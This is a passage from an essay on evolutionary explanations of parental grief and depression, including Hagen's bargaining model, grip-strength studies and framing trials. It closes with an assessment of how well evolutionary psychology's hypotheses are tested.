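Even if grief matched reproductive value perfectly, we still wouldn't know what grief does, if it does anything. It may be a by-product of attachment. An infant that protests when its mother leaves is more likely to get her back, and an adult who searches for a missing partner may find them. The same reaction occurs when the other person has died, even though it is then useless. May (2026) similarly suggests in *Why Do We Grieve?* that adult grief may be an unavoidable consequence of emotions that are useful in childhood.

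The psychologist John Archer, who has made the most thorough case for this view, argues that grief does too much harm for selection to have favoured it directly, and that it survives because attachment is so valuable. Chimpanzee mothers sometimes carry a dead infant for days, which makes sense if giving up on a living infant would be a far worse mistake. Bereaved people often think for a moment that they have seen or heard the dead person. White and Fessler studied 164 people who had recently lost a pet and found that similar mistakes about the pet were more common in those who had been more attached to it, and became rarer with time. The strongest predictor was how often people looked at photographs of the animal. They suggest that part of the mind treats a realistic photograph as a sign that the animal is still around. However, owners who miss a pet more may also look at its picture more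 often. Grief over a pet is good evidence that attachment can cause grief even where no genes are at stake.

Nesse doubts the by-product theory. Selection has produced ways to turn off pain once an injury heals, so he sees no reason why it couldn't have produced attachment without so much suffering after a loss. Some people do seem to form such attachments. In a study of older Americans interviewed six months after losing a spouse, 17 per cent said they had never felt intense pain or grief over the loss, though their marriages had been much like other people's.

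In Nesse's theory, grief is a specialised form of sadness that helps people deal with the loss of a relative. A mother whose child has just drowned gets her other children out of the water, warns other people and keeps away from that place in future. Parents who dread such pain will also take more care beforehand.

Like anticipated shame, this dread works best if it is proportional to what is at stake, so it might follow a child's reproductive value. Suppose a child's survival is worth 100 units to the parents' reproduction, and watching the child by the river reduces the chance of drowning by 2 percentage points. Watching is then worth up to 2 units of lost time and food, and parents whose dread weighs 100 in their decisions will give up to that much and no more.

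But the match needn't be very close. If the dread weighs 95 instead of 100, the parents will misjudge only precautions that require between 1.9 and 2 units, and will lose at most 0.1 each time. Parents who feel no dread lose far more than parents who feel slightly too little. This suggests that selection strong enough to create grief may be too weak to fine-tune it, although Yudkowsky assumes it could do so. A child's reproductive value is only a rough measure of what the parents stand to lose, because it ignores the care the child still needs. Yudkowsky wondered whether subtracting that care would make the correlation even higher.

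The fear of grief explains why parents are careful better than it explains why they mourn. If the benefit comes from the fear, the months of actual grief after a child's death seem wasteful. Grieving may teach the parents something, or seeing them suffer may convince others that grief is worth fearing. Nesse admits that much of the guilt and brooding seems pointless, and attributes this to a crude mechanism that selection has not refined.

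Winegard and colleagues (2014), in *Grief Functions as an Honest Indicator of Commitment*, offer a third theory, which gives the months of mourning a purpose. They argue that people's choices of friends and spouses helped shape grief. Although the dead can't reciprocate, mourning shows other people how deeply the mourner becomes attached. As with Frank's blush, this works only if the display is hard to fake.

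Suppose a reputation for devotion is worth 10 units. Each month of staying at home takes 1 unit from a devoted mourner, who has little interest in parties and new romances anyway, and 3 from a pretender, who would have enjoyed them. Devoted people will mourn for up to ten months to keep their reputation, while pretenders will give up after a little over three. If people expect six months of mourning, they can tell the two apart. This would help explain why grief lasts so long and why people are suspicious of anyone who recovers quickly. Nesse mentions a man who was convicted of his wife's murder mainly because he showed so little grief when he heard that she was dead.

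Of the three theories, only this one treats grief as a strategic signal in the game-theoretic sense, because the value of mourning depends on how others interpret it and how many people fake it. The spouses who felt no intense grief are a problem for the theory. Their marriages had been no worse than average, so observers who distrust people who don't grieve would often be wrong. However, people whose marriages had been more ambivalent did grieve less, so grief may still carry some information. Much crying also happens in secret, where no one else can see it, though a feeling that is hard to fake might also be hard to suppress in private.

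The review *On the nature of grief* distinguishes accounts in which grief is a by-product, improves later decisions, influences other people, or has a value that depends on the context. These theories can be combined, since grief could have begun as a by-product of attachment and later become useful as a warning or a signal. The age curve fits the deterrent theory most directly, but grief would follow the same curve as a by-product if attachment were strongest at the ages when a child's reproductive value is highest.

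### Mourning a child, not grandchildren

In all three theories, parents mourn the child. They may also mourn the wedding they will never attend and the grandchildren they will never meet, but these are part of the life their child has lost. A woman of 80 whose daughter dies at 55 has lost no future grandchildren, but people would still expect her to grieve deeply.

Yudkowsky distinguishes evolutionary cause from motive in parental grief, as he does with anger. Genes explain why there are parents who love their children, but those parents love their children for the children's own sake. Accusing them of a hidden interest in reproduction would be like accusing a supermarket cashier of seeing the groceries correctly only to spread the cashier's genes.

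This conclusion is sound, but the 1989 study adds little support for it. The argument relies on the difference between two correlations based on ten ages. Even if the difference is real, a parent's mind might be calculating reproductive value with out-of-date death rates. The grief of the 80-year-old mother and of parents who lose an adopted child is better evidence.

The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating these questions with Yudkowsky at the time, objected that even if parents don't track modern fertility, it doesn't follow that they care about children only for the children's own sake. Yudkowsky agreed that parents might unknowingly favour children with better prospects, or grieve less for a child who was already ill, but he denied that they have reproductive value as a goal, conscious or otherwise. He seems to be right about this, because parents' feelings can depend on a child's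 health without the parents aiming for grandchildren.

Hanson's view of motives in general was more cynical. In the discussion of *Cynicism in Ev-Psych (and Econ?)* (Yudkowsky, 2009), he and Yudkowsky disagreed about why the logician Raymond Smullyan wrote puzzles in informal language. Yudkowsky thought Smullyan simply wanted readers to understand them. Hanson replied that people have evolved to do things that signal high status while believing, where possible, that they have nobler reasons. He later explained that Smullyan might well have consciously intended to be understood, but that he himself was more interested in distant causes.

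This framing removes much of the disagreement, since a distant cause is not a motive. But Hanson also thought that most behaviour mixes inherited strategies with conscious and unconscious calculation, and that we often can't tell how much each contributes. In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), he and Kevin Simler make the stronger claim that people often hide selfish motives from themselves, partly because this makes the motives easier to hide from others. Such a motive would be in the mind now, so Yudkowsky's boundary between causes and motives does not rule it out.

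### How to find a hidden motive

People can't report a motive they have hidden from themselves, so Yudkowsky suggests looking at what happens when circumstances change. A brain that is pursuing a goal, even unconsciously, should adjust when the old behaviour no longer serves that goal, while an inherited reaction may continue. For example, if managers are rude to subordinates to show their status, they should be less rude when they are anonymous. If the rudeness is just an inherited habit, anonymity might make no difference.

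The clearest test of the motive behind parental grief would keep the child's age and health the same and change only the prospect of grandchildren. If parents secretly cared about reproduction, learning that a child was infertile should greatly reduce their dread of losing that child. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be very disturbed to discover that parents generally did not grieve for a child they believed to be sterile. The lower grief for unhealthy children does not show this, because illness changes much more than fertility.

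A hidden wish to look devoted would need a different test. Researchers could compare how bereaved people behave alone and in company, but more tears in company wouldn't be enough, because an inherited reaction might include a rule to cry when help is near, as infants do. A flexible response to a new situation would be better evidence. Suppose a widower moves to a town where people regard weeping as insincere, and without noticing the change, he soon stops weeping and talks about his wife's good works instead. He would seem to have a hidden motive for how he shows his grief. Showing that he also had a hidden motive for grieving would take further evidence, such as a change in how he feels when he is alone.

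## Depression and the step from a population to one person

Most bereaved people keep some interest in other people and in the future. Someone who loses interest in almost everything may have major depression, which psychiatrists diagnose when a person has at least five of nine symptoms within two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The other symptoms include poor sleep, tiredness, guilt, trouble concentrating and suicidal thoughts. Depressed people get less done and often drive others away, so depression looks even less useful than grief.

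In *The Bargaining Model of Depression*, Hagen (2003) regards minor depression as the mental equivalent of physical pain and thinks it is almost certainly an adaptation. The severe symptoms are harder to explain because they have no obvious use. Hagen proposes that major depression is a way for people to bargain when they can't get what they need by being angry.

### A strike within the family

Suppose a woman has a new baby, and her husband and parents leave nearly all the work to her. She can't easily leave them, and they aren't afraid of her temper. But they want the baby to thrive, and they rely on her for many other things. If she loses interest in the baby and the other work, everyone is worse off, including her and the baby, and her family has a reason to do more. Econlib (2006) quotes Hagen's comparison of depression with a labour strike, and adds that our ancestors, like families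 today, could not easily hire a replacement.

A strike also makes the complaint believable. Suppose the help she wants is worth 20 units to her. Each week she withdraws, she loses what she would have got from taking part in her life, which is 1 unit if it is going badly and 5 if it is going well. A contented woman would therefore gain nothing by holding out for more than four weeks, while a desperate one could hold out for nearly twenty. If she is still holding out after the fourth week, her family can tell that she is in need. If her withdrawal loses them 3 units a week and helping would lose them 12, they do better to help whenever they expect the strike to last more than another four weeks. She also learns something from the delay about how much they value her contribution, since a family that values it highly will usually give in sooner.

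None of this requires the woman to plan anything. Her suffering is real, and so is any danger to her life.

In *Credible sadness, coercive sadness*, Hagen and Syme argue that ordinary sadness isn't always enough to get help, because tears work well when family and friends already want to help but badly when helping is a burden and they have reason to doubt the need. On this view, depression differs from sadness in the amount of conflict in a person's closest relationships.

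Some evidence fits the comparison of depression to a strike. Depressed people are often angry and in conflict with those around them, and they cooperate less. *Strength is negatively associated with depression* (Smith, Rosenström and Hagen, 2022) also describes an experiment in which people read stories about someone in need. Readers were more convinced of the need, and more willing to help, when the person was depressed than when the person only cried, and both effects were strongest when the person was suicidal. But the readers didn't have to live with the person in the story. Hagen and Syme acknowledge that depression alienates others, and a strike fails if it drives away the people who were supposed to give in.

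It is also unclear why the strike would have to be so destructive. *One problem, too many solutions* (Számadó, Czégel and Zachar, 2019) examines the related case of young animals begging their parents for food. The classic models predict exactly how much an animal must lose by begging for the signal to stay honest, but only if that loss doesn't depend on the animal's condition. In the example of the new mother, it does, because she loses less by withdrawing when her life is going badly. So the theory of honest signals can't by itself show that a believable plea for help must be as harmful as major depression.

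### Strength and depression

An angry threat works best for someone who can carry it out, and Sell's studies suggest that stronger men get angry more easily. Withdrawing help works for anyone whose help is valuable, however weak they are. So in the same conflict, a stronger person should be more likely to become angry and a weaker person more likely to become depressed. Men have about 90 per cent more upper-body strength than women on average, and women are about twice as likely to have depression. Hagen and the psychologist Tom Rosenström proposed in 2016 that the difference in strength partly explains the difference in depression.

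They tested this with a large American health survey that measured grip strength, and in 2022 they and Smith repeated the test with the survey's next round. The new round included 4,384 adults aged 18 to 60, about 3,650 of whom gave enough information to analyse. Participants squeezed a measuring device with each hand and answered nine questions about symptoms of depression, which gave a total score from 0 to 27. Women averaged 3.8 and men 2.4 (d = 0.34). About 12 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men scored at least 10, which the researchers counted as depressed, though more people are counted as depressed with this cutoff than with diagnostic interviews. The sex difference in grip strength was far larger (d = 2.5).

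Stronger people were less depressed, as the theory predicts. The researchers then estimated how much of the sex difference would disappear if women were as strong as men, assuming that strength really does protect people from depression:

| | Share of the sex difference that strength accounts for | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 survey | 63% | 10–150% |
| 2013–14 survey | 39% | 5–77% |
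| Both surveys | 48% | 18–83% |

In the second survey, the researchers estimated that being female raised the rate of depression by 6.4 percentage points. Strength accounted for about 2.5 of these points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 4.9. Some predictions failed. When they took account of body size, or of income and education, strength no longer clearly predicted who scored above the cutoff, although it still predicted people's scores.

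The estimates also involve a large extrapolation. The average man's grip strength is 3.3 standard deviations above the women's average, a level that only about one woman in 2,000 reaches if women's strength follows a bell curve. The researchers therefore had to estimate the link between strength and depression mostly from differences within each sex, and then extend it across the gap between the sexes.

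Low strength may simply be a sign of poor health. In *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model*, the link between low strength and depression was no longer significant once Hagen and Rosenström controlled for several measures of health, especially physical disability. They argued that disability also makes people worse at fighting. That is true, but this argument makes the theory harder to test, because almost any illness that weakens people could then count as evidence for it.

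Depression might also make people weaker. Smith and colleagues excluded 42 people who seemed not to have squeezed as hard as they could, and the results barely changed. This check addresses low effort during the test, but not the possibility that months of inactivity had already weakened depressed people.

The results for suicidal thoughts are inconsistent. According to the theory, these thoughts are an especially strong signal of need, so they should be more common in weaker people. In 2016, this was true of men, but stronger women reported more suicidal thoughts than weaker women. In 2022, when the researchers analyzed each symptom separately for men and women together, stronger people reported fewer suicidal thoughts.

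The survey did not ask about conflict, anger or support from others, and conflict is the most important omission. A man whose wife dies and whose family supports him has nothing to bargain for, so his strength shouldn't matter. A study that asked about all three could test whether strength protects people in a dispute with their families more than it protects people who are grieving among friends.

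### Other uses for a low mood

Weaker people probably also lose more contests, and an alternative theory starts from those losses. In the social competition model, which *Why Depressed Mood is Adaptive* summarises, people who have lost status withdraw from further conflicts that would make their position worse. Their low mood shows a rival that they have given up, so the rival has no reason to attack again. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* describes a broader version, in which people at risk of exclusion watch for signs of rejection, take fewer social risks and behave in ways that calm competitors and attract support. Someone who submits accepts worse terms instead of holding out for better ones, as a striker does. If depression is submission, it should lift once the attacks stop, even if nobody offers help.

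Another possibility is that depressed people withdraw in order to think. A woman deciding whether to leave her husband may need to think about it undisturbed for weeks, and losing interest in everything else would let her do that. Some supporters of this idea expect the body to divert energy from the muscles to the brain, so they too would predict that depressed people are weaker. But trouble concentrating is a symptom of depression, and going over the same failure every night is different from solving a problem. In a comment on Psychiatry at the Margins' *The impact of framing depression as a functional signal*, the psychiatrist Ronald Pies writes that he looked into the theory and found little evidence for it. *Is Depression “Evolutionary” or Just “Adaptive”?* points out that even if depression helps people solve problems, this doesn't make it a product of selection. The tendency to become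 depressed would also have to be heritable and to have helped people survive or reproduce.

In *Evolutionary psychiatry*, Nesse (2023) thinks researchers don't have to choose among these theories. He thinks low mood evolved for many situations in which effort is likely to be wasted or harmful, such as an infection, a lost contest, a season of scarcity or a goal that stays out of reach. Someone who is ill needs to rest, and someone who has applied to the same university five times may need to stop applying. This is plausible, but a theory that gives low mood so many functions can explain almost any episode after the fact. It becomes testable if each situation produces its own pattern of symptoms, which Nesse thinks happens to some extent.

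Nesse is much more doubtful about severe depression. He thinks researchers in his own field often make the mistake of looking for the benefits of a disease, when they should ask why selection left people vulnerable to it. Bergstrom and Meacham (2016), in *Depression and anxiety*, likewise see depressive disorders as harmful by-products of useful mechanisms.

Hagen and Syme reply that most major depression doesn't behave like a brain disorder. In many early studies, about 80 per cent of cases followed at least one adverse event. Half of the episodes in a recent population study ended within six months, and about three-quarters within a year. The researchers who developed the diagnostic criteria studied patients but didn't check whether the criteria could distinguish a disorder from ordinary sorrow.

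These are good reasons to doubt that everyone who meets the criteria has something wrong with their brain, but weaker reasons to think that depression has a function. A broken leg also follows an adverse event and usually heals within a year, but breaking a leg did not benefit our ancestors. Hagen and Syme allow that some cases, such as those among psychiatric inpatients, may be disorders.

### Why a good alarm is often wrong

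An emotion can work as it should and still be useless most of the times people feel it, as with running from a rustling bush. Nesse calls this the smoke-detector principle, because people accept an alarm that goes off over burnt toast if it will also go off in a real fire. Suppose a panic attack uses 100 calories, and failing to panic when a predator is nearby leads to a loss of 100,000. Panic is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above one in 1,000.

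Nesse concludes that 999 out of 1,000 panic attacks will be false alarms. This is an upper limit, because it applies only to the faintest cue worth reacting to. If a cue signals a predator one time in ten, nine out of ten alarms are false. Either way, a long record of needless panic doesn't show that the panic response is malfunctioning.

Nesse suggests that the smoke-detector principle may apply to low mood too, because waiting often does less harm than challenging a stronger rival or searching for food that isn't there. But whether low mood is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts. Suppose each day of it does 1 unit of harm, and it could prevent a loss of 30 units. One day is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above one in thirty. A month does as much harm as the loss itself, so it would not be worthwhile even if the loss were certain. The principle is therefore a poor explanation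 of a depression that lasts half a year, though it explains a gloomy weekend well.

Nesse's explanation of long episodes relies more on vicious circles. Someone who expects to fail stops trying, so they have no successes to change their mind. Someone who feels worthless avoids friends and becomes lonelier. Repeated episodes also seem to make the next one easier to set off. Researchers don't yet know whether this is damage or a sensible adjustment to a life in which things keep going wrong.

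### What the averages leave open

Even if Hagen were right about our ancestors, it would not follow that a particular depressed person is bargaining. One reason is that very different individuals can produce the same average. In the hawk-dove game, the 40 per cent of hawks could be the same people fighting every time, or everyone could have a 40 per cent chance of fighting in each contest. To tell which, we would have to follow people from one contest to the next. Over ten contests, 60 per cent of people would never fight in the first case, compared with about 6 in 1,000 in the second.

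Hagen and Syme cite an American survey in which up to 10 per cent of people had had major depression in the past year, and 17 per cent at some time in their lives. If everyone had an independent 10 per cent chance each year, about 88 per cent would have had it within twenty years. People do forget past episodes, but probably not often enough to explain so large a gap, so some must be much more prone to depression than others. The figures don't show why. Those people might have inherited a lower threshold for depression, or they might be stuck in a bad marriage.

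A link between two things across a population is also a poor guide to what would happen if one of them changed in a single person. People who see a physiotherapist every week have worse backs than people who never go, even though each visit may help. Similarly, researchers have found that stronger people are less depressed, but we can't tell from this whether a given patient would feel better if she were stronger.

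Strength is only weakly linked to depression. In the 2016 study, strength, age and sex together explained 1.5 per cent of the variation in depression scores. Most of the weakest people were not depressed, and some of the strongest were. Even if strength explained the whole difference in depression rates between the sexes, we could not tell which of the 12 in every 100 women who are depressed would have been well if they had been stronger.

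Modern conditions may matter too. A depressed person today can see nobody for a week, which was hardly possible in a small band of hunter-gatherers. An employer can replace a worker who loses all interest in the job, so a strike that might have worked on relatives fails on an employer. But Nesse warns that we lack good evidence for blaming modern life in general. Studies that followed the same population over time have not consistently found large increases in depression, and some anthropologists have found depression in societies very different from ours.

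The psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis concluded in 1934 that about a third of his depressed patients were reacting to their circumstances, a third were overreacting to them, and a third had a mood unrelated to them. Nesse's impression after treating thousands of patients is similar. These are two clinicians' judgements, not measurements, and hospitals and family doctors see different kinds of patient. But if the proportions are even roughly right, a theory that explained the first group perfectly would still be wrong about most patients.

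### Finding out about one patient

Suppose the new mother sees a doctor, who wonders whether she is depressed because her family won't help. The doctor first needs to know whether the dispute came before the depression, since her exhaustion and gloom could have started the arguments. Even if the dispute came first, that would not prove that it caused the depression. Hagen and Syme cite a study of female twins which found that stressful events do cause depression, but that about a third of the link arises because people prone to depression are more likely to get into stressful situations.

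Her history matters for the same reason. If she has been depressed several times before, including when life was going well, the quarrel with her husband may explain only a small part of her depression. The same is true if she has a thyroid problem, which can lower mood and which a blood test can detect, or an infection, which can cause tiredness and loss of interest. The doctor should also ask about periods of unusual energy and confidence, since these could point to bipolar disorder.

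A standard checklist of stressful events may miss the problem. One of Nesse's patients insisted she had no reason to be depressed, because she had just tripled her salary by joining a brokerage firm. She was reluctant to mention that she had given up her career as an artist to take the job. Nesse recommends going through each part of a patient's life: friends and status, work, family, money, health and abilities, and love and sex. For each, the doctor asks what the person has, wants and fears, and what stands in the way.

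The most useful evidence is what makes the mother's mood change. If she is bargaining, her mood should lift when her husband agrees to do a lasting share of the work. But his help would also give her more sleep, which might improve her mood whichever explanation is right. A hired night nurse would give her the same sleep without any concession from him. If the nurse helped just as much, exhaustion would be the better explanation. If the mother was depressed because she couldn't decide whether to stay in the marriage, she should improve once she had decided, whichever way she chose. If she had been pursuing a goal she could not reach, she might improve after giving it up, as Nesse reports people often do.

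Doctors can rarely arrange such neat comparisons. Most episodes of depression end within a year, so an improvement after a single concession could be a coincidence. It would be stronger evidence if the woman's mood repeatedly improved when her husband helped and worsened when he stopped. Even then, the doctor would have learned what affects her mood but not why the capacity for depression evolved.

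Her treatment does not have to wait for an answer. Doctors relieve pain even though pain is useful, and this is usually safe because the body has other defences. They are more careful when the defence is vital, such as coughing in a patient with pneumonia. Similarly, Nesse sees no reason to withhold treatment from someone whose low mood may be useful, but he thinks it is worth looking for a bad situation that could change. People with suicidal thoughts need urgent help whichever theory is right.

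### Telling people that depression is a signal

An evolutionary explanation might help patients even if nobody can confirm that it applies to them. *Framing Depression As a Signal Promotes Positive Impacts on Offset Efficacy* (Schroder, Devendorf and Zikmund-Fisher, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 877 people who said they had been depressed at some time. They imagined being depressed now and meeting a psychologist online. Half watched videos in which the psychologist described depression as a disease like cancer or diabetes, with biological, behavioural and environmental risk factors. The rest watched videos in which the psychologist described it as a signal that something in their life needed attention.

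People who heard that depression is a signal were less worried about others knowing that they had a mental illness than people who heard that it is a disease, but the effect was small (d = 0.15). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the signal group would be less worried only about 54 times in 100. The signal group was also more likely to believe that depression is useful, though this mostly shows that they had listened to the videos. The two groups had similar attitudes to treatment, so the signal message did not seem to put people off seeking help. Among men, the only clear difference was in the belief that depression is useful.

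The researchers counted three of their six predictions as successful, including that people would feel more able to reduce their own symptoms. Psychiatry at the Margins counts only two, because that effect appeared in the positively worded questions but not in the measure as a whole. None of the participants had received psychotherapy or medication from a psychiatrist. Schroder told PsyPost, in *The surprising psychological benefits of framing depression as a functional signal*, that the results may not apply to other people and that the long-term effects are unknown.

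Three later experiments separated the idea that depression is biological from the idea that something is broken. *New study shows the “chemical imbalance” theory of depression may hinder patient agency* (Petrova, 2026) describes how the psychologist Elizabeth Kneeland and her colleagues asked 296, 279 and 148 adults, respectively, to read about a fictional patient called Alex. In the first experiment, everyone read that part of Alex's brain was overactive. Some then read that it was malfunctioning, and others that it was working as it should by warning her that her needs were not being met. The second experiment replaced the overactive brain region with low serotonin, and the third compared biological causes with events such as the death of a friend.

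Compared with readers who had learned that Alex's brain was malfunctioning, readers who thought her depression had a function considered her more able to recover. They were also more inclined to blame her for being depressed, and they found the explanation slightly less believable. This blame is a serious drawback because many depressed people already feel guilty. Kneeland and her colleagues recommend that anyone who uses this explanation also say clearly that the patient is not at fault.

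All of these participants were imagining a consultation or judging a fictional patient, so the experiments can't show whether the message helps people recover. The researchers also didn't check whether the explanation was true of the person hearing it. A better trial would include patients in treatment and record beforehand whether each had a problem that could plausibly have caused the depression. The message might encourage patients with such a problem to deal with it, but lead others to search for one that doesn't exist. A reader of Psychiatry at the Margins who has bipolar disorder describes that danger. This reader had meaningful work and good relationships during a mild depression, and found it more helpful to think of the mood as a temporary part of an illness than to ask what was wrong with their life.

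## What the seven explanations establish

The seven explanations have been supported in very different ways. The explanation of guilt has a detailed model, but nobody has tested the model's most distinctive prediction. The explanation of anger has more than twenty experiments behind it but no model of a population. The table uses the best version of each explanation.

| | Explicit game? | Equilibrium derived? | Prediction that rivals don't share? | What the evidence concerns |
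|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Yes | Yes, if cheats can't look honest | Partly: an angry face matters only when the threat is doubtful | Present behaviour |
| Anger | No | No | Yes, against equity theory: less anger when the offender gains more | Present judgements in several cultures |
| Guilt | Yes | Yes, for some costs of apologising | Yes, but untested: larger amends where remorse is hard to read | Present behaviour |
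| Shame | Only for hiding after an offence | Only for hiding | Yes: other people's opinions matter even when the act is the same | Present judgements in many cultures |
| Jealousy | No | No | Partly: no sex difference for same-sex affairs | Present judgements, and mate guarding in other species |
| Parental grief | Only informally, for mourning as a signal | No | Weak: attachment could produce the same age curve | Present judgements, mostly about imagined deaths |
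| Depression | Only by analogy with a strike | No | Yes, but untested: strength matters mainly in conflicts | Present symptoms and strength |

The guilt model is the strongest because it includes fakers and gives the conditions under which they fail. The commitment model also has an equilibrium, but it leaves out the players most likely to disrupt it. Theories of anger disagree most clearly, since equity theory predicts the opposite result. The explanation of jealousy comes closest to having evidence about past selection, although mate guarding in birds supports only the broad idea that males protect their paternity.

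A successful prediction supports a theory over a rival only to the extent that the result was less likely under the rival. If a result has a 90 per cent chance under the bargaining theory of anger and a 30 per cent chance under equity theory, observing it triples the odds in favour of the bargaining theory. But the same result might have an 80 per cent chance under the ordinary moral idea that a good reason excuses some harm. Against that rival, the odds would rise by only an eighth, and it would take about nine independent results of that kind to triple them.

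### From a stable strategy to an evolved purpose

Even if guilt is stable in a model, the claim that human guilt evolved to repair cooperation requires four more things to be true. The model's payoffs must resemble those our ancestors faced. Ancestral populations must have started in a state from which evolution leads to guilt rather than universal cheating. The feeling itself must have produced the behaviour, which a model of behaviour alone can't show. And people must have inherited the tendency through their genes rather than learned it from one another. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 per cent.

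Modellers often choose payoffs for convenience. O'Connor points out that they choose the numbers in a prisoner's dilemma arbitrarily, because only the order of the numbers makes it that game. But the order doesn't determine what evolves. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round, w, is at least one half. If two cheats get 1.8 each instead of 1, the order is the same, but cooperating does at least as well as cheating only if 2 ≥ 3 − 1.2w, so w must be at least five sixths. Nobody knows how many surviving children a hunter lost by being cheated, so a modeller could pick whichever numbers fit their view of whether early humans cooperated.

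A game may also have several stable outcomes. In a version of the cake game that Volkov describes, players can demand only 3, 5 or 7 of the ten slices. It is stable for everyone to demand 5, because a newcomer who demands 3 or 7 gets less. A mixture of modest players, who demand 3, and greedy players, who demand 7, is also stable. A modest player always gets 3, while a greedy one gets 7 from a modest player and nothing from another greedy one. The two types do equally well when three sevenths of the population, or about 43 per cent, are modest. A newcomer who demands 5 gets it only from the modest players, averages about 2.1 slices and dies out.

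Most starting populations in this game end in equal division. That would help explain why fairness is common if many populations had arrived at it independently. It explains less about a capacity that evolved once, in one species, because we don't know that this species' population began from a starting point that leads to equal division.

Kitcher and other critics object that modellers know too little about the conditions in which morality began. Volkov replies that there is a good deal of evidence about *Homo heidelbergensis*, an early human species of the middle Pleistocene, which ended about 130,000 years ago. Researchers have studied who dealt with whom, how groups gained members, how unequal they were and whether they fought each other. A modeller could use this evidence to set the size and structure of a population. It would be much harder to learn from bones and tools how many fewer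 children a person had because of a reputation for weakness. O'Connor also reports a worry that researchers may fill gaps in the evidence with the beliefs of their own culture.

### Genes and culture

A custom of apologising could spread the same way as a gene for guilt, but culture and evolution aren't simple alternatives. In *Beyond nature versus culture*, Nettle argues that evolved mechanisms make people open to social influence. He distinguishes evoked culture, in which the same inherited capacity responds differently to different conditions, from transmitted culture, which people learn from one another.

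Researchers could test this distinction by studying jealousy, which is more severe in societies where parents invest more in their children. They could study families who have moved from such a society to one where fathers do less. If the difference is evoked, the next generation's jealousy should depend on how much the fathers around them now invest. If it is transmitted, their jealousy should resemble that of whoever taught them what to expect from a partner, even if fathers' behaviour has changed.

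Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, argue that the real disagreement is usually about how specialised the mind's inherited parts are. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, for instance, thinks people inherit a "starter kit" that includes social motives, attention to faces and voices, and a general ability to learn by association. In her view, other people then teach them abilities that many evolutionary psychologists consider inborn, such as understanding what someone else is thinking. Reading is a complex and useful skill that develops this way. Shame might too, if children inherit a dislike of losing friends and learn which acts drive friends away. It would then protect a person's standing without being an adaptation for that purpose.

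Nettle and Scott-Phillips argue that nearly all psychology is evolutionary, because it assumes that mental mechanisms do something useful, and that usefulness ultimately comes from natural selection. This argument may ease a dispute between academic camps, but it also makes calling shame "evolved" less informative. Supporters of the information threat theory make the riskier claim that selection shaped shame for a distinct function.

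Genetic change may also follow cultural change. O'Connor describes the Baldwin effect, in which a learned behaviour gradually becomes more innate. Suppose a community shuns anyone who won't make amends. People who apologise easily will do better there, and any genes that make apologising easier will spread. After enough generations, guilt would be partly a product of selection, but the custom would have created the conditions that favoured it. Researchers asking whether genes or culture explained the guilt would have to specify which stage they meant.

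### Just-so stories and failed predictions

The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin published the best-known criticism of adaptive explanations in 1979. They compared some traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches under the dome. Any dome on round arches has such spaces, but the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists accepted an adaptive explanation once it sounded plausible and ignored other explanations that were just as good.

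Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*, concede that in 1979 researchers had done little to test evolutionary hypotheses about humans. They reply that many tests have followed and that some hypotheses have failed. One of the failed hypotheses was that male homosexuality evolved because men without children helped their relatives raise more children. A man shares half of his genes with a child and a quarter with a niece or nephew. If he goes without two children, he would have to help four additional nieces or nephews survive just to pass on as many of his genes. According to Costello and colleagues, no evidence comes close to showing this.

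That hypothesis failed so clearly because it implied a number. Most of the predictions in the seven cases give only the direction of an effect, and many would count little against the hypotheses if they failed. A good check, suggested by Costello and colleagues, is to ask whether the hypothesis could still be true if the prediction were false. If strong men had proved no angrier than weak ones, anger might still have evolved for bargaining, because bargaining power might have come mainly from allies or wealth.

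The article overrates the evidence on jealousy. It lists the hypothesis about sex differences among those with exceptionally strong support, and Buss, who proposed that hypothesis, co-wrote the article. It also cites the Norwegian school study as evidence that jealousy emerges in adolescence. But the sex difference was already present in the youngest pupils, so the study can't show when jealousy emerges.

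Costello and colleagues also defend revising a hypothesis when a prediction fails. They follow the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists could reasonably protect a theory's central assumptions as long as their revisions led to new discoveries. For example, evolutionary psychologists once expected that rumours of a rival's promiscuity would always make the rival less attractive. Later work found that the tactic helps women who are competing for a long-term partner, but it may backfire when men want a brief relationship. This revision is useful because researchers can use it to predict when the tactic should fail. By contrast, the suggestion that firewood is worth more to Shuar men than researchers had assumed has so far only accounted for a failed prediction.

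In his commentary *Components of evolutionary psychology are falsifiable*, the psychologist David Moore (2025) criticises this defence. He accepts that some parts of the theory can be tested, but objects that Lakatos's approach shields its core. He also argues that a developmental explanation will always be more useful, because natural selection only filters traits, while development builds the adaptations we see in each individual. Costello told PsyPost, in *Evolutionary psychology is unfalsifiable?*, that his team's reply to Moore and another commentator, Geary, pointed to the theory's other strengths, such as its value in suggesting research.

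Moore is right that selection doesn't build anything in a particular child. But each generation inherits from the last, so repeated selection can explain why children have a system that develops into guilt at all. Moore's approach is more useful for explaining why one child feels guilty about lying and another doesn't.

### Matching present minds to past ones

In *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019), the philosopher Subrena Smith raises a problem that more experiments on living people may not solve. To show that jealousy evolved to guard a partner, researchers would have to show that our ancestors had a mental mechanism with that function, and that ours descends from it and still has the same function. Smith calls this the matching problem and concludes that evolutionary psychology, as researchers now practise it, is impossible.

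Finding the same reactions everywhere doesn't show that they are inherited. In *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (ProSocial World, 2020), Smith explains that similar experiences could have made ancient and modern minds alike without either inheriting the mechanism. It is also unclear what researchers should match between ancient and modern minds. Escaping predators could be one problem with one mechanism, or many smaller problems, each of which divides further. Similarly, anger at an unfaithful lover and anger at an ungrateful friend could come from one mechanism or two.

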